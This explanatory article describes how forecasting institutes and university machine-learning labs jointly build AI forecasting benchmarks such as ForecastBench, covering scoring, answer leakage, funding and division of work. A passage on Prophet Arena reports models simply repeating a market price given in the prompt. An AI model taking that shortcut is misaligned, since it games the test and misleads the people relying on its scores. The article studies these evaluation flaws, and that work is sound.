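# How forecasting researchers and academic machine-learning labs build AI evaluations together

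## Why forecasting researchers and machine-learning labs work together

Forecasting research studies how accurately people can put probabilities on future events and what makes them more accurate. Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, including the large language models that run chatbots. In the 2020s, forecasting organisations and university machine-learning labs began to build evaluations of AI systems together. The best-known result is ForecastBench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that began with a grant for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to work with Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Language models and skilled human forecasters give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. *ForecastBench* (Karger,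 Chen and colleagues, 2024) described the first version and reported that expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model of the day. The paper's seven authors worked mainly at FRI, Berkeley and New York University.

### From expert judgment to superforecasters

The forecasting side of the partnership goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could then mean. So he collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong. The results, published in 2005, covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who were overconfident and had trouble outdoing even simple statistical models. Harford writes that they barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock,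 Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, interpret the study more cautiously because the experts had been promised anonymity and nobody publicly won or lost, so they had no special reason to do their best.

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, then funded and ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how five university teams competed to find the best ways of getting probability estimates from a crowd and combining them. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* page lists Berkeley among the prime contractors and machine learning among the research areas, so the two fields were already in contact more than a decade before ForecastBench.

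Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions. It also randomly assigned people to different working conditions so the researchers could estimate where its lead came from. Tetlock and colleagues credit roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them against common biases, and having them work in teams or markets instead of alone. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over plain averaging. The winning formula averaged the forecasts and then moved the result towards 0 or 1, on the reasoning that people who each hold part of the evidence know more together than their average suggests.

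The project also selected the top 2% of its forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams, with five teams of twelve in the second year. Experts the researchers consulted disagreed sharply about whether this would work. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average the next year, as they should have if the forecasters had mostly been lucky. In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the researchers call them "partly discovered and partly created", because practice, commitment and good team-mates mattered as well as ability. This complicates using superforecasters as a benchmark for AI, since some of their accuracy came from the conditions they worked in.

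### Research institutes, platforms and commercial suppliers

Several kinds of organisation grew out of this work or alongside it, and a machine-learning lab gets something different from each.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Tetlock, mostly produces studies and methods. In its December 2022 announcement, it described the earlier tournaments as a proof of concept and set out to study what they had left open, such as very unlikely events, outcomes decades away and questions too complex for a single forecast. It had just finished a tournament in which over 200 domain experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century.

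Forecasting platforms have an established group of forecasters and a continuing supply of questions. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, reports about three million predictions on about 21,000 questions, of which about 9,200 have an answer so far. Hypermind, which began in 2000 as NewsFutures, runs prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price is the crowd's probability estimate. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports 1,141 resolved markets and roughly a million trades since May 2014. According to Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, Tetlock asked the company to join the Good Judgment Project in 2012 because of its knowledge of prediction markets.

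Good Judgment Inc is the commercial successor of the winning team. Its *Forecasting Services* page advertises a network of nearly 200 superforecasters. Clients can subscribe to the network's forecasts, commission forecasts on their own questions, and buy training workshops.

The categories overlap. Metaculus hires out its best forecasters, Hypermind has corporate and government clients, and Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment. But the organizations' interests differ, and this affects how they judge a benchmark. FRI needs many questions that it can generate and score cheaply. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision makers, and *Not So Fast*, its July 2026 attack on ForecastBench, warns that forecasting on other questions risks becoming "a parlor game". The piece also objects that FRI had superforecasters work largely alone, without the discussion and updating that their method depends on.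 Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an obvious stake in humans staying ahead. Its objection about working conditions is still fair, given how much teamwork helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project's own experiments.

### Scoring a probability

All of these organisations insist on numbers because readers can misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. Mellers and colleagues retell a case from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success and wrote that it had "a fair chance". President Kennedy apparently took this to mean a higher probability.

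A probability forecast uses a number between 0 and 1 instead of a phrase. The question must also have a resolution, meaning that the outcome settles it under a rule fixed in advance. One ForecastBench question from September 2025 asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record on 28 October according to Wikipedia, which anyone can check on that day.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

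Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Some of the tournament literature, including Mellers and colleagues, adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. The last column shows the score they should expect from reporting different probabilities.

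| Reported forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score at a true 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Honesty does best, and this holds for any belief. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

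The forecaster controls only the term (*f* − *p*)², which is zero exactly when *f* = *p*. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the true probability is 80%, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.32 under that score, while a forecast of 1.0 has an expected penalty of 0.20, so a contest scored that way would teach people or models to exaggerate.

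Skill cannot remove the leftover term *p*(1 − *p*). It is large for toss-ups and tiny for near-certainties, so raw scores on different questions are not directly comparable. Luck also affects scores, since a perfectly judged forecast of 0.8 still gets a poor score of 0.64 one time in five. Only averaging over many questions evens this out. Karger and colleagues note that an earlier contest, in which a combination of twelve language models rivalled a human crowd, had too few questions to support precise claims.

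### Forecasting by models and forecasting about models

The partners share two tasks, which are easy to confuse because both involve forecasts and AI.

One reason forecasting researchers and machine-learning labs work together is to measure how well models forecast events such as elections, prices or conflicts. These evaluations, which include ForecastBench, compare the models' forecasts with people's.

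The other is for people to forecast how well models will do on benchmarks, for example what the best score on a mathematics test will be in a year. The models' later results resolve the questions. Steinhardt's lab and Hypermind ran a contest of this kind.

Skill at ordinary forecasting does not seem to carry over well to forecasting AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 near-term questions from its tournament on threats to humanity that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further set of predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. So superforecasters can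 set a high standard for judging a model's election forecasts and still be poor at predicting what that model will be able to do next year.

The tasks overlap in one unusual case. A round of FRI's recurring survey on AI progress, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses that round.

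### Why test a model on questions nobody can answer yet

Most benchmarks are fixed lists of questions with known answers, and they become less useful over time. One reason is saturation, which occurs when models score so near the top that their results no longer distinguish them. This soon happens on most fixed tests. Another is leakage, which occurs when a model has access to the answer it is supposed to work out. The answer may be in its training data, or the model may find it with a search tool during the test.

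Forecasting tests that use past events also suffer from leakage. Researchers had tried to avoid it by choosing questions that resolved after a model's knowledge cut-off, the date its training data ends. Karger and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this approach. New models have later cut-offs, so they can't be tested on the same questions. Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a set from questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and it was too old for the newest models within the year. The stated cut-offs are also only estimates, and later rounds of training can add newer facts. Developers also have a financial reason to make their scores look good.

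Web search makes tests on past questions even less reliable. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, examines several claims that models had matched top human forecasters on past questions. One system narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions, but only after a statistical correction that nobody applied to the crowd, and Halawi reported informally that the result did not hold on other questions. Misdated web articles may also have given the system some of the answers. Telling a model to act as if it did not know the outcome does not solve the problem. The review cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between forecasts made under that instruction and forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome.

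A question about the future closes both routes, because no document containing the answer exists yet. The research group Epoch AI gives this as a reason for tracking ForecastBench results, along with the comparison with humans. Harford adds that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that a scored prediction tests the judgment behind those justifications. This reason would have applied to Tetlock's cold-war analysts too. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger went further in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, calling forecasting a valuable proxy for general intelligence because it draws on data gathering, causal reasoning and a feel for probability. Their claim is more a hope than a finding, because some questions require little more than looking up a base rate.

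The price is delay. FRI waits 50 days before it adds a model to the main leaderboard, and some questions take years to resolve.

Whether forecasting also escapes saturation is less clear than it was in 2024, when the models had obvious room to improve. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. FRI noted that superforecasters are a reference point and that models may surpass them. That seems right, but the *p*(1 − *p*) term, averaged over all the questions, still limits how far models can improve, and nobody knows how large it is or how much room remains.

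### What each side lacks alone

A machine-learning lab can run dozens of models in an afternoon, but it usually has no panel of people whose accuracy has been checked on hundreds of earlier questions. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters takes thousands of dollars and several weeks. Even with FRI's connections, expense limited the human part of ForecastBench. In the first round, the models received 1,000 questions and the humans 200, and Karger and colleagues gave the humans no questions about pairs of events because expert time was too expensive. Without such a panel, a lab can use forecasts from whoever happened to be active on a public platform.

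Writing questions that can be scored is also hard. "Will unrest in the Philippines get worse?" is too vague to score. The ForecastBench version specifies a database of conflict events and compares the number of riots in the 30 days before a given date with the 30-day average over the previous 360 days. People who have run forecasting tournaments learn to write questions this precisely, usually after arguments over questions with two defensible answers.

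Forecasting organisations, in turn, lacked experience with language models. FRI's founding announcement listed planned projects on finding good forecasters cheaply, early signs of AI risk, questions that may never resolve, and helping organisations make decisions. None involved testing a language model, and the open jobs were for analysts, editors and research assistants. The Berkeley researchers had already built a forecasting system around language models. Karger and colleagues reused its methods for sorting questions by subject, filtering out bad ones, and giving a model retrieved news before it answers. They ran 17 models on the first question set.

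The gap has narrowed since. Hypermind spun out its own AI forecasting tool in 2025. Metaculus runs tournaments between its best human forecasters and AI bots, many entered by hobbyists. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers a season with ten professionals and 274 bots, in which the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots was not statistically significant. New human forecasts are still hard to get. As of July 2026, FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and planned the next round for autumn 2026.

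## Setting up a joint project and dividing the work

### The call and the grant

ForecastBench grew out of a funding programme that was mainly for benchmarks of language-model agents. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in late 2023. An agent here is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results to it. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually every task within five to twenty years, while others thought they would make a modest difference to a few industries and then stall. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard and realistic enough that a good score would make sceptics less confident in their view and a bad score would reassure people who were worried.

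Part of its evidence that existing tests could not do this came from FRI's tournament on threats to humanity. Experts who feared AI gave the same forecasts as those who didn't for scores on well-known tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so learning the real scores would have done little to resolve their disagreement.

Open Philanthropy cared most about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity), whether its hardest tasks matter in the real world, and whether scores would rise gradually as models improved. It was willing to give up cheap scoring, exact repeatability and a large number of tasks to get these. It expected to make grants of $300,000 to $3 million, and closed the grant programme in July 2024 after giving out $25 million.

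FRI's usual work did not qualify for this funding, because the rules excluded studies that collect expert opinion about AI's effects and listed FRI's own tournament as an example. To get the money, FRI had to build a test and run models on it, so it nearly had to find a machine-learning partner. FRI also knew the programme well, since its research director, Ezra Karger, was one of 13 outsiders whom Open Philanthropy thanked for comments on a draft of the call.

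Open Philanthropy gave FRI $100,000 to work with Steinhardt's lab on a forecasting benchmark for language models, a third of the smallest amount it had told applicants to expect. Under the same programme, it gave about six times as much, $606,600, to the company FutureSearch for a similar benchmark on forecasting geopolitical events.

ForecastBench only partly fits the programme's criteria. It has a thousand questions and scores them cheaply and automatically, but Open Philanthropy had been willing to give up those advantages. The Brier score does give a gradual scale. But the programme ruled out tests in which a model only answers a prompt, and most of the first ForecastBench runs were of that kind. The closest to an agent was a version in which the model wrote its own news searches. Some of the questions are also not very consequential. One is whether the town of Abbeville in France will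 be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The grant may have been small because of this poor fit, or because the project could reuse a lot of existing work and so cost little.

Karger and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant that lets them maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027. It is unclear whether the $100,000 was meant to cover that whole period, because the same funder pays for much of FRI's general work.

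### The authors and the missing professor

Four of the paper's seven authors, Karger, Houtan Bastani, Zachary Jacobs and Philip Tetlock, belong to FRI. Karger also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Tetlock is also at the University of Pennsylvania. Danny Halawi and Fred Zhang were at Berkeley, and Chen Yueh-Han was at New York University. The paper lists Karger, Bastani and Chen as equal contributors.

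The grant names Jacob Steinhardt's lab, but he is not an author and does not appear in the acknowledgements. Halawi, Zhang and Chen, however, had been his only co-authors on the lab's 2024 paper on forecasting with language models. In practice, then, the collaboration was with three of the four people behind the lab's forecasting system, one of whom was by then listed at another university. Steinhardt may have supervised them, or may only have brought the two sides together, but it is unclear from the paper which he did.

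### Who did which job

The paper gives more detail about what the team did than about who did it. The last column of the table shows the kind of evidence for each entry. "Inference" means the entry is based only on people's affiliations and earlier work.

| Task | Who did it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question supply | Four forecasting platforms and five data providers; FRI probably wrote the templates that turn data into questions | Paper for the sources; inference for the templates |
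| Data permissions | The authors, from Manifold, Metaculus and the conflict database ACLED | Paper, without individual names |
| Ethics approval | An institutional review board | Paper, by protocol number only |
| Human surveys | Probably FRI | Inference |
| Prompts | The Berkeley lab's earlier paper supplied the basic ones; Sam Glover and Molly Hickman wrote others | Paper and acknowledgements |
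| News retrieval | Method from the lab's earlier paper; Halawi, Zhang and Chen probably set it up | Paper for the method; inference for the people |
| Engineering | Mostly FRI | Code repository |
| Scoring | Unclear for the first version; FRI staff since 2025 | Later FRI posts |
| Upkeep | FRI | Code repository and later FRI posts |

The forecasting institute, FRI, shared the work on the models with the Berkeley lab instead of handling only the human forecasters. Two superforecasters, Glover and Hickman, wrote instructions for the models, and FRI owns the code. Much of what the Berkeley lab contributed already existed when the project began, including a set of past questions on which the team tested models before choosing three for a combined forecast. Using this earlier work may be how the team accomplished so much with $100,000.

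The engineering entry is uncertain. In the code repository of Karger and colleagues, Bastani had opened 25 of the 26 listed issues (notes of bugs and jobs to do), and Jacobs had made both of the listed pull requests (proposals to change the code). These records show who was maintaining the system but not who wrote it, and researchers at Berkeley or NYU may have contributed a good deal in other ways.

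Two jobs in the table are easy to overlook when planning a benchmark, and the omission is hard to fix later. One is getting permission to use the questions. ForecastBench publishes its questions and answers so that others can check the results or train models on them. The terms of Manifold and Metaculus forbid redistribution, so Karger and colleagues obtained express permission from both. Without it, they would have lost 1,127 of the 2,060 market questions in their first question bank. Polymarket's terms allowed the use, and the questions from the fourth platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, are in the public domain.

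The authors met a representative of ACLED and got its approval, even though the data licences already allowed everything they wanted to do. This was sensible, since ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 4,375 dataset questions and could change its terms if it felt badly treated. A forecasting institute is probably better placed than a machine-learning lab to ask a forecasting platform for this sort of favour, though it is unclear from the paper who asked.

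The other job is getting ethics approval. The benchmark needed forecasts from people, so a review board had to approve the study, and participants had to sign a consent form. The form warned them that anyone might use their forecasts and written reasoning to train AI systems. The team then removed personal details from the written answers by hand. If the form had mentioned only research use, the team could not have released the reasoning without asking 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters for consent again.

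### A university lab with market data

A lab can also build an evaluation without a forecasting partner, as Haifeng Xu's lab at the University of Chicago did with Prophet Arena. The platform, described in the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, picks events from Kalshi, a US prediction market, favouring heavily traded ones. It gathers news about each event, and models give a probability for each possible outcome, with their reasons. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in. Once the outcome is known, the platform scores the forecasts and updates a public leaderboard. The lab's paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), covers more than 1,300 resolved events and scores forecasts on accuracy, calibration (whether events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time) and economic value.

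An evaluation built on Kalshi's markets is much simpler to run. Kalshi has already written the questions and will settle them, and its prices provide a human comparison for free. The lab doesn't need to recruit a panel of forecasters, collect consent forms or consult a second institution.

A market price is an odd human baseline, though. It mixes the views of an unknown group of traders, some of whom may be using AI themselves, and it exists only for events that people want to bet on. Comparing a model with a price can also produce misleadingly impressive anecdotes. In one match, the model o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and a bet at that price would have returned about nine times the stake. But by the model's own estimate, such a bet would lose 70% of the time, so one win is very little evidence of forecasting skill,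 and a long run of such bets would be more informative.

Asking about future events rules out memorised answers, but a model can still look up the market price and repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found several models repeating the price on ForecastBench when it was in the prompt. This is a reason to doubt the claim by Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, that Prophet Arena is "the only benchmark that can't be hacked".

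### A platform with open entry

Metaculus divides the work in a third way in its FutureEval tournaments. It provides the questions, the human forecasters and the scoring system, and outsiders supply the bots, so no one has to negotiate over data or authorship. Professional forecasters and bots can also answer the same questions in the same season, which isn't currently possible with ForecastBench because its human forecasts are from 2024.

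Open entry makes it harder to tell why a bot did well. It may win because of its underlying model, or because its builder wrote better search code or averaged more forecasts. This doesn't matter much for finding out how good AI forecasting can get, but tracking the progress of the models themselves requires runs with everything else held constant, which a platform has to do itself.

ForecastBench has since borrowed the idea. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), FRI invited outside teams to enter with any method built on a language model. FRI gives each team a private upload folder, releases 500 questions at midnight UTC on the due date, and accepts answers until the end of that day. It publishes the forecasts a day later and starts resolving them after two weeks. Teams may keep their code secret. FRI controls the questions and the scoring,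 while companies and hobbyists do much of the work on models that a university partner might once have done. FRI also keeps a separate leaderboard for models without added tools, which makes it easier to tell whether a good score came from the model or the tools.

### People who belong to both sides

A shared researcher, rather than a contract, can also link the partners. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) moved the forecasting questions into simulated worlds. Its only connection to Berkeley was Nick Merrill, who listed both FRI and the university as affiliations. The November version (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) lists Merrill under FRI alone, and Berkeley no longer appears in the paper.

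A joint project is easier when one person works for both institutions, because nothing has to be handed over and that person can know both how to word a question and how to run a model. But readers who see a university's name on a paper may assume that a second group checked the work, which may not have happened. The connection also seems fragile, since it disappeared within five months.

Rival groups in this field exchange ideas, speakers and probably entrants, so they are less separate than these arrangements suggest. The 2026 workshop *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence* at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had both Xu and Karger on its organising committee, along with researchers from Carnegie Mellon and NYU Shanghai. Before the workshop, hackathon participants built forecasting agents and competed on the Prophet Arena leaderboard.

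The choice of arrangement may not matter much for ranking models against each other. Lee and colleagues report that scores in their simulated worlds correlate at 0.90 with FutureEval, which is run by a platform, and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which is run by a university lab. This suggests that the two don't rank models in very different orders. The choice matters far more for comparing models with people, because a model that beats a market price may not beat a team of paid professionals or a group of superforecasters surveyed once. A lab that wants a panel of known forecasters needs a partner who can supply one, but a lab that can use a market price instead does not.

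### Papers earn credit and upkeep does not

Unlike most benchmarks, a live forecasting benchmark still has most of its work ahead when the paper comes out. Every night the ForecastBench code has to fetch new data from nine sources, check which questions have resolved and recalculate the scores. Any of the sources can change its format without warning. The most common label on open issues in the repository was "data", followed by "leaderboard" and "bug", and issues took an average of three months to close.

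Academic careers reward little of this work. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a top machine-learning conference. A publication there helps a young researcher get a degree or a job, but repairing a data feed two years later does not. Doctoral students also leave, and their supervisor's new students have their own projects.

The people credited on ForecastBench changed as these incentives would predict. Bastani, Simas Kučinskas and Karger, all of FRI, wrote the October 2025 update. The new main score of 2026 comes from *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds. Bastani made all the recent updates listed for the ForecastBench datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. None of the Berkeley or NYU authors is named in any of these. They may have kept advising informally, but FRI was now doing the visible work.

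Some of this division of labour is sensible, because an institute with permanent staff and multi-year funding is better placed than a university lab to run a nightly service. But upkeep also involves choices that affect how forecasters rank, and the partner still involved in the project made them. In the October 2025 update, Bastani and colleagues replaced the ranking method, split the leaderboard in two and imposed the 50-day wait for new models. Others rely on the rankings too, including Epoch AI, which takes its forecasting results directly from the ForecastBench leaderboard.

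The upkeep also seems to rest on very few people. If Bastani left, FRI would have to replace someone who opened nearly every issue in the repository and updated the data. A joint project could guard against this by writing maintenance into the grant as a paid job with a named deputy. FRI's posts already name the people who do this work, and a joint project could also make maintainers authors of later technical reports.

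### One funder

Open Philanthropy funds most of the organisations discussed here. It gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $6.3 million over three years for research on forecasting and, in February 2025, a further $10.08 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*). It also gave $1.07 million for a panel of experts to forecast AI progress. ForecastBench's own grant was $100,000, less than 1% of the combined total of about $17.6 million. The benchmark therefore depends on Open Philanthropy both for its grant and for the salaries of staff at FRI, which maintains it.

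The obvious alternatives are not independent of Open Philanthropy either. FutureSearch received $606,600 from the same programme, and Metaculus received $2.75 million (*Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*). If Open Philanthropy lost interest in forecasting, several benchmarks could run short of money at once.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for its last round of forecasting grants offered $8–10 million for AI tools that forecast or reason well. Applicants proposing new tests of forecasting accuracy had to make a strong case that their tests would improve on ForecastBench and two other existing efforts. This protected established benchmarks but made it harder for newcomers with different ideas to get funding. In February 2026, after applications had closed, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.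 The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. ForecastBench's funding may be safer than most, because its original grant came from the budget for AI risks.

If the money does run out in mid-2027, the authors promise only that the existing data will stay online. Without new questions, ForecastBench would become the kind of fixed test it was built to replace. Some of its existing questions would also still be open, because forecasters in the first round gave probabilities for dates as far off as July 2034, seven years after the promised funding ends. Unless someone scores those forecasts, the effort that went into them will be wasted.

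A single funder can also influence what researchers choose to measure, even without changing the results. Concern about AI risk prompted the 2023 funding call, so applicants described their projects in those terms. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy interfered with ForecastBench's findings, but it would be healthier if some of the money came from funders with other interests, such as government agencies that buy forecasts.

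### Partners with an interest in the result

Almost everyone who knows enough to help build a forecasting benchmark has a stake in its results. Metaculus supplies questions to ForecastBench and also runs a competing evaluation. Kalshi makes money from trading, and people may trade more if they believe that AI models can beat its prices. Companies that enter their own systems want to rank high on the leaderboard, and FRI openly offers the chance to do so as a reason to take part.

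FRI has its own ties to human forecasting through Tetlock, who co-founded Good Judgment. These ties could bias the institute towards human forecasters, but any such bias did not stop it from announcing in July 2026 that machines had caught up with them. If the institute wants attention, it also has a motive to report dramatic AI progress, and the two pressures may partly cancel.

Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it had no part in designing the study, and it wants the next round to address its objection about working conditions. Its advice would be useful, but a say in the design would also let it help decide how hard the human forecasters are to beat. FRI could reasonably compromise by asking for the advice in public, publishing its plan before collecting any forecasts, and keeping the final decision on the design.

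Publishing the data and code partly protects against all of these interests. Anyone can download ForecastBench's questions, answers and forecasts and rerun the scoring code, so a partner who manipulated the scores would risk being found out. Rerunning the code helps much less against bias in the design, such as a choice of questions that happens to favour one side.

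## Writing questions whose answers models cannot already know

### Testing models on the past

Before ForecastBench, researchers usually tested models on past events from after their training cutoff, because they could check such forecasts the same day. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), Zou, Xiao and colleagues called this "retrodiction" and built the Autocast dataset for it. Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so his lab was already taking questions from forecasting platforms two years before the ForecastBench paper.

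Autocast contains 6,707 questions from three public tournaments. It was a clear improvement on an earlier dataset by crowdworkers with no forecasting experience, which included a question about how many people "the Representative of an internet" would speak to by September 2019. Zou and colleagues trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved over the following year. They also collected more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date and let models use only articles from before the question closed or resolved. The best model got 65% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human crowd's final forecasts.

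The Autocast team planned to keep adding questions, but by 2024 the newest models had training data from after Autocast's test period. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore had to build a new dataset for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They gathered 48,754 questions from five platforms and removed vague, personal and little-traded ones, leaving 5,516 yes/no questions. All 914 test questions opened after 1 June 2023, by which time their models' training data had supposedly ended.

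They also had to choose the dates on which to simulate a forecast. One of their questions, opened on 17 April 2023, was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off by the end of the month. It resolved "yes" on 20 April. A question like this can end early only if the event happens, so spacing the simulated dates between opening and resolution would have given a hint about the answer. Halawi and colleagues used the planned closing date instead. The *k*th of five simulated forecasts comes

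(closing date − opening date − 1)^(*k*/5)

days after the question opens. For a question open for 33 days, that means days 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The researchers then dropped any dates after the question had resolved.

### How the answers leak back in

Even in this set, some questions revealed their own answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answer and asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be known until 2040. Similarly, if a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 appears in a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, the war must have started by then. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's set and at least 10% in another team's. The remedy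 is to use only questions where every possible answer could be verified by the day of the test, which leaves fewer questions.

Writing questions from old news articles is worse, because news mostly covers things that happened, so the question itself can hint at the answer. One such question, which nobody would think to ask beforehand, was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions of this kind without giving it any news, and it picked the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time. The same approach reached only 55% and 59% on questions from Metaculus and Manifold, so questions that people write before the event seem to contain much weaker clues.

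Search engines leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated, because they rank old pages using current information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gives prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Filtering out misdated pages doesn't help. A cruder search engine whose rankings don't reflect later events would help, but it would also find worse articles.

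Paleka and colleagues also give an example of an unreliable training cutoff. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, but it leaves less time between the limit and the test. That gap is shrinking anyway as developers release models sooner after their training data ends, so tests on the past have fewer questions, most of them short-range.

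Paleka and colleagues have no proof that these leaks inflated any published score. If the leaks help every model equally, the ranking of models may not change. In comparisons with people, however, the leaks help only the models, because the human forecasters on these platforms made their predictions without hindsight.

### Filling the question bank

Asking only about the future avoids these problems but requires a large supply of questions that a computer can settle later. Karger and colleagues use nine sources. The first four in the table are platforms whose users write the questions. For the other five, the code writes questions by filling in templates, which Paleka and colleagues list in their paper.

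| Source | Questions in the bank at publication | What the questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 915 | Whatever its users trade on, especially sport |
| Metaculus | 722 | Mixed, with many on science, politics and security |
| Manifold | 405 | Mixed |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 18 | Mixed |
| ACLED | 3,220 | Will a type of conflict event become more common in a country, or more than ten times as common? |
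| Yahoo! Finance | 509 | Will a share price be higher? |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Will a chess player's rating or ranking hold up, a swimming record survive, or a vaccine exist? |
| FRED (US central-bank data) | 166 | Will an economic or financial series have risen? |
| DBnomics | 52 | Will a French weather station be warmer? |

That makes 6,435 questions, and the nightly update adds new ones and removes those that have resolved. The system gives priority to heavily traded platform questions, which tend to be better written. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, sorts the questions by subject and rejects poor ones. Almost all of its rejections came from Manifold, where anyone can open a market, even on personal matters such as whether they will go to the gym. It removed 33 of the 405 Manifold questions.

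Only about nine templates produced the 4,375 dataset questions. Some of the questions seem very easy. Wikipedia supplied 215 in the health category, presumably all from the vaccine template, and for most diseases "no vaccine by next month" is a safe answer. The template for a tenfold rise in conflict is more carefully designed. It adds one to the past average before multiplying, so a single riot in a country that normally has none doesn't count as a tenfold rise.

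Every other Sunday, the original system released 1,000 questions to the models. Half were single questions, 250 from the platforms and 250 from the data series, and half were pairs of questions. The system was designed to draw equally from each source, then evenly across subjects within each source. The 200 questions that people received were all single questions, 100 from the platforms and 100 from the data series.

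This rule partly answers Paleka and colleagues' complaint that more than half the question bank is about security and defence. Most of those questions come from ACLED, which gets only about 50 places because five data sources share 250 equally. But equal shares are arbitrary too. DBnomics also gets about 50, so nearly every French weather station in the bank appears in each round, and French temperatures count for as much as armed conflict across the world. The RAND Forecasting Initiative had only 18 questions, so the other platforms must have filled its remaining places.

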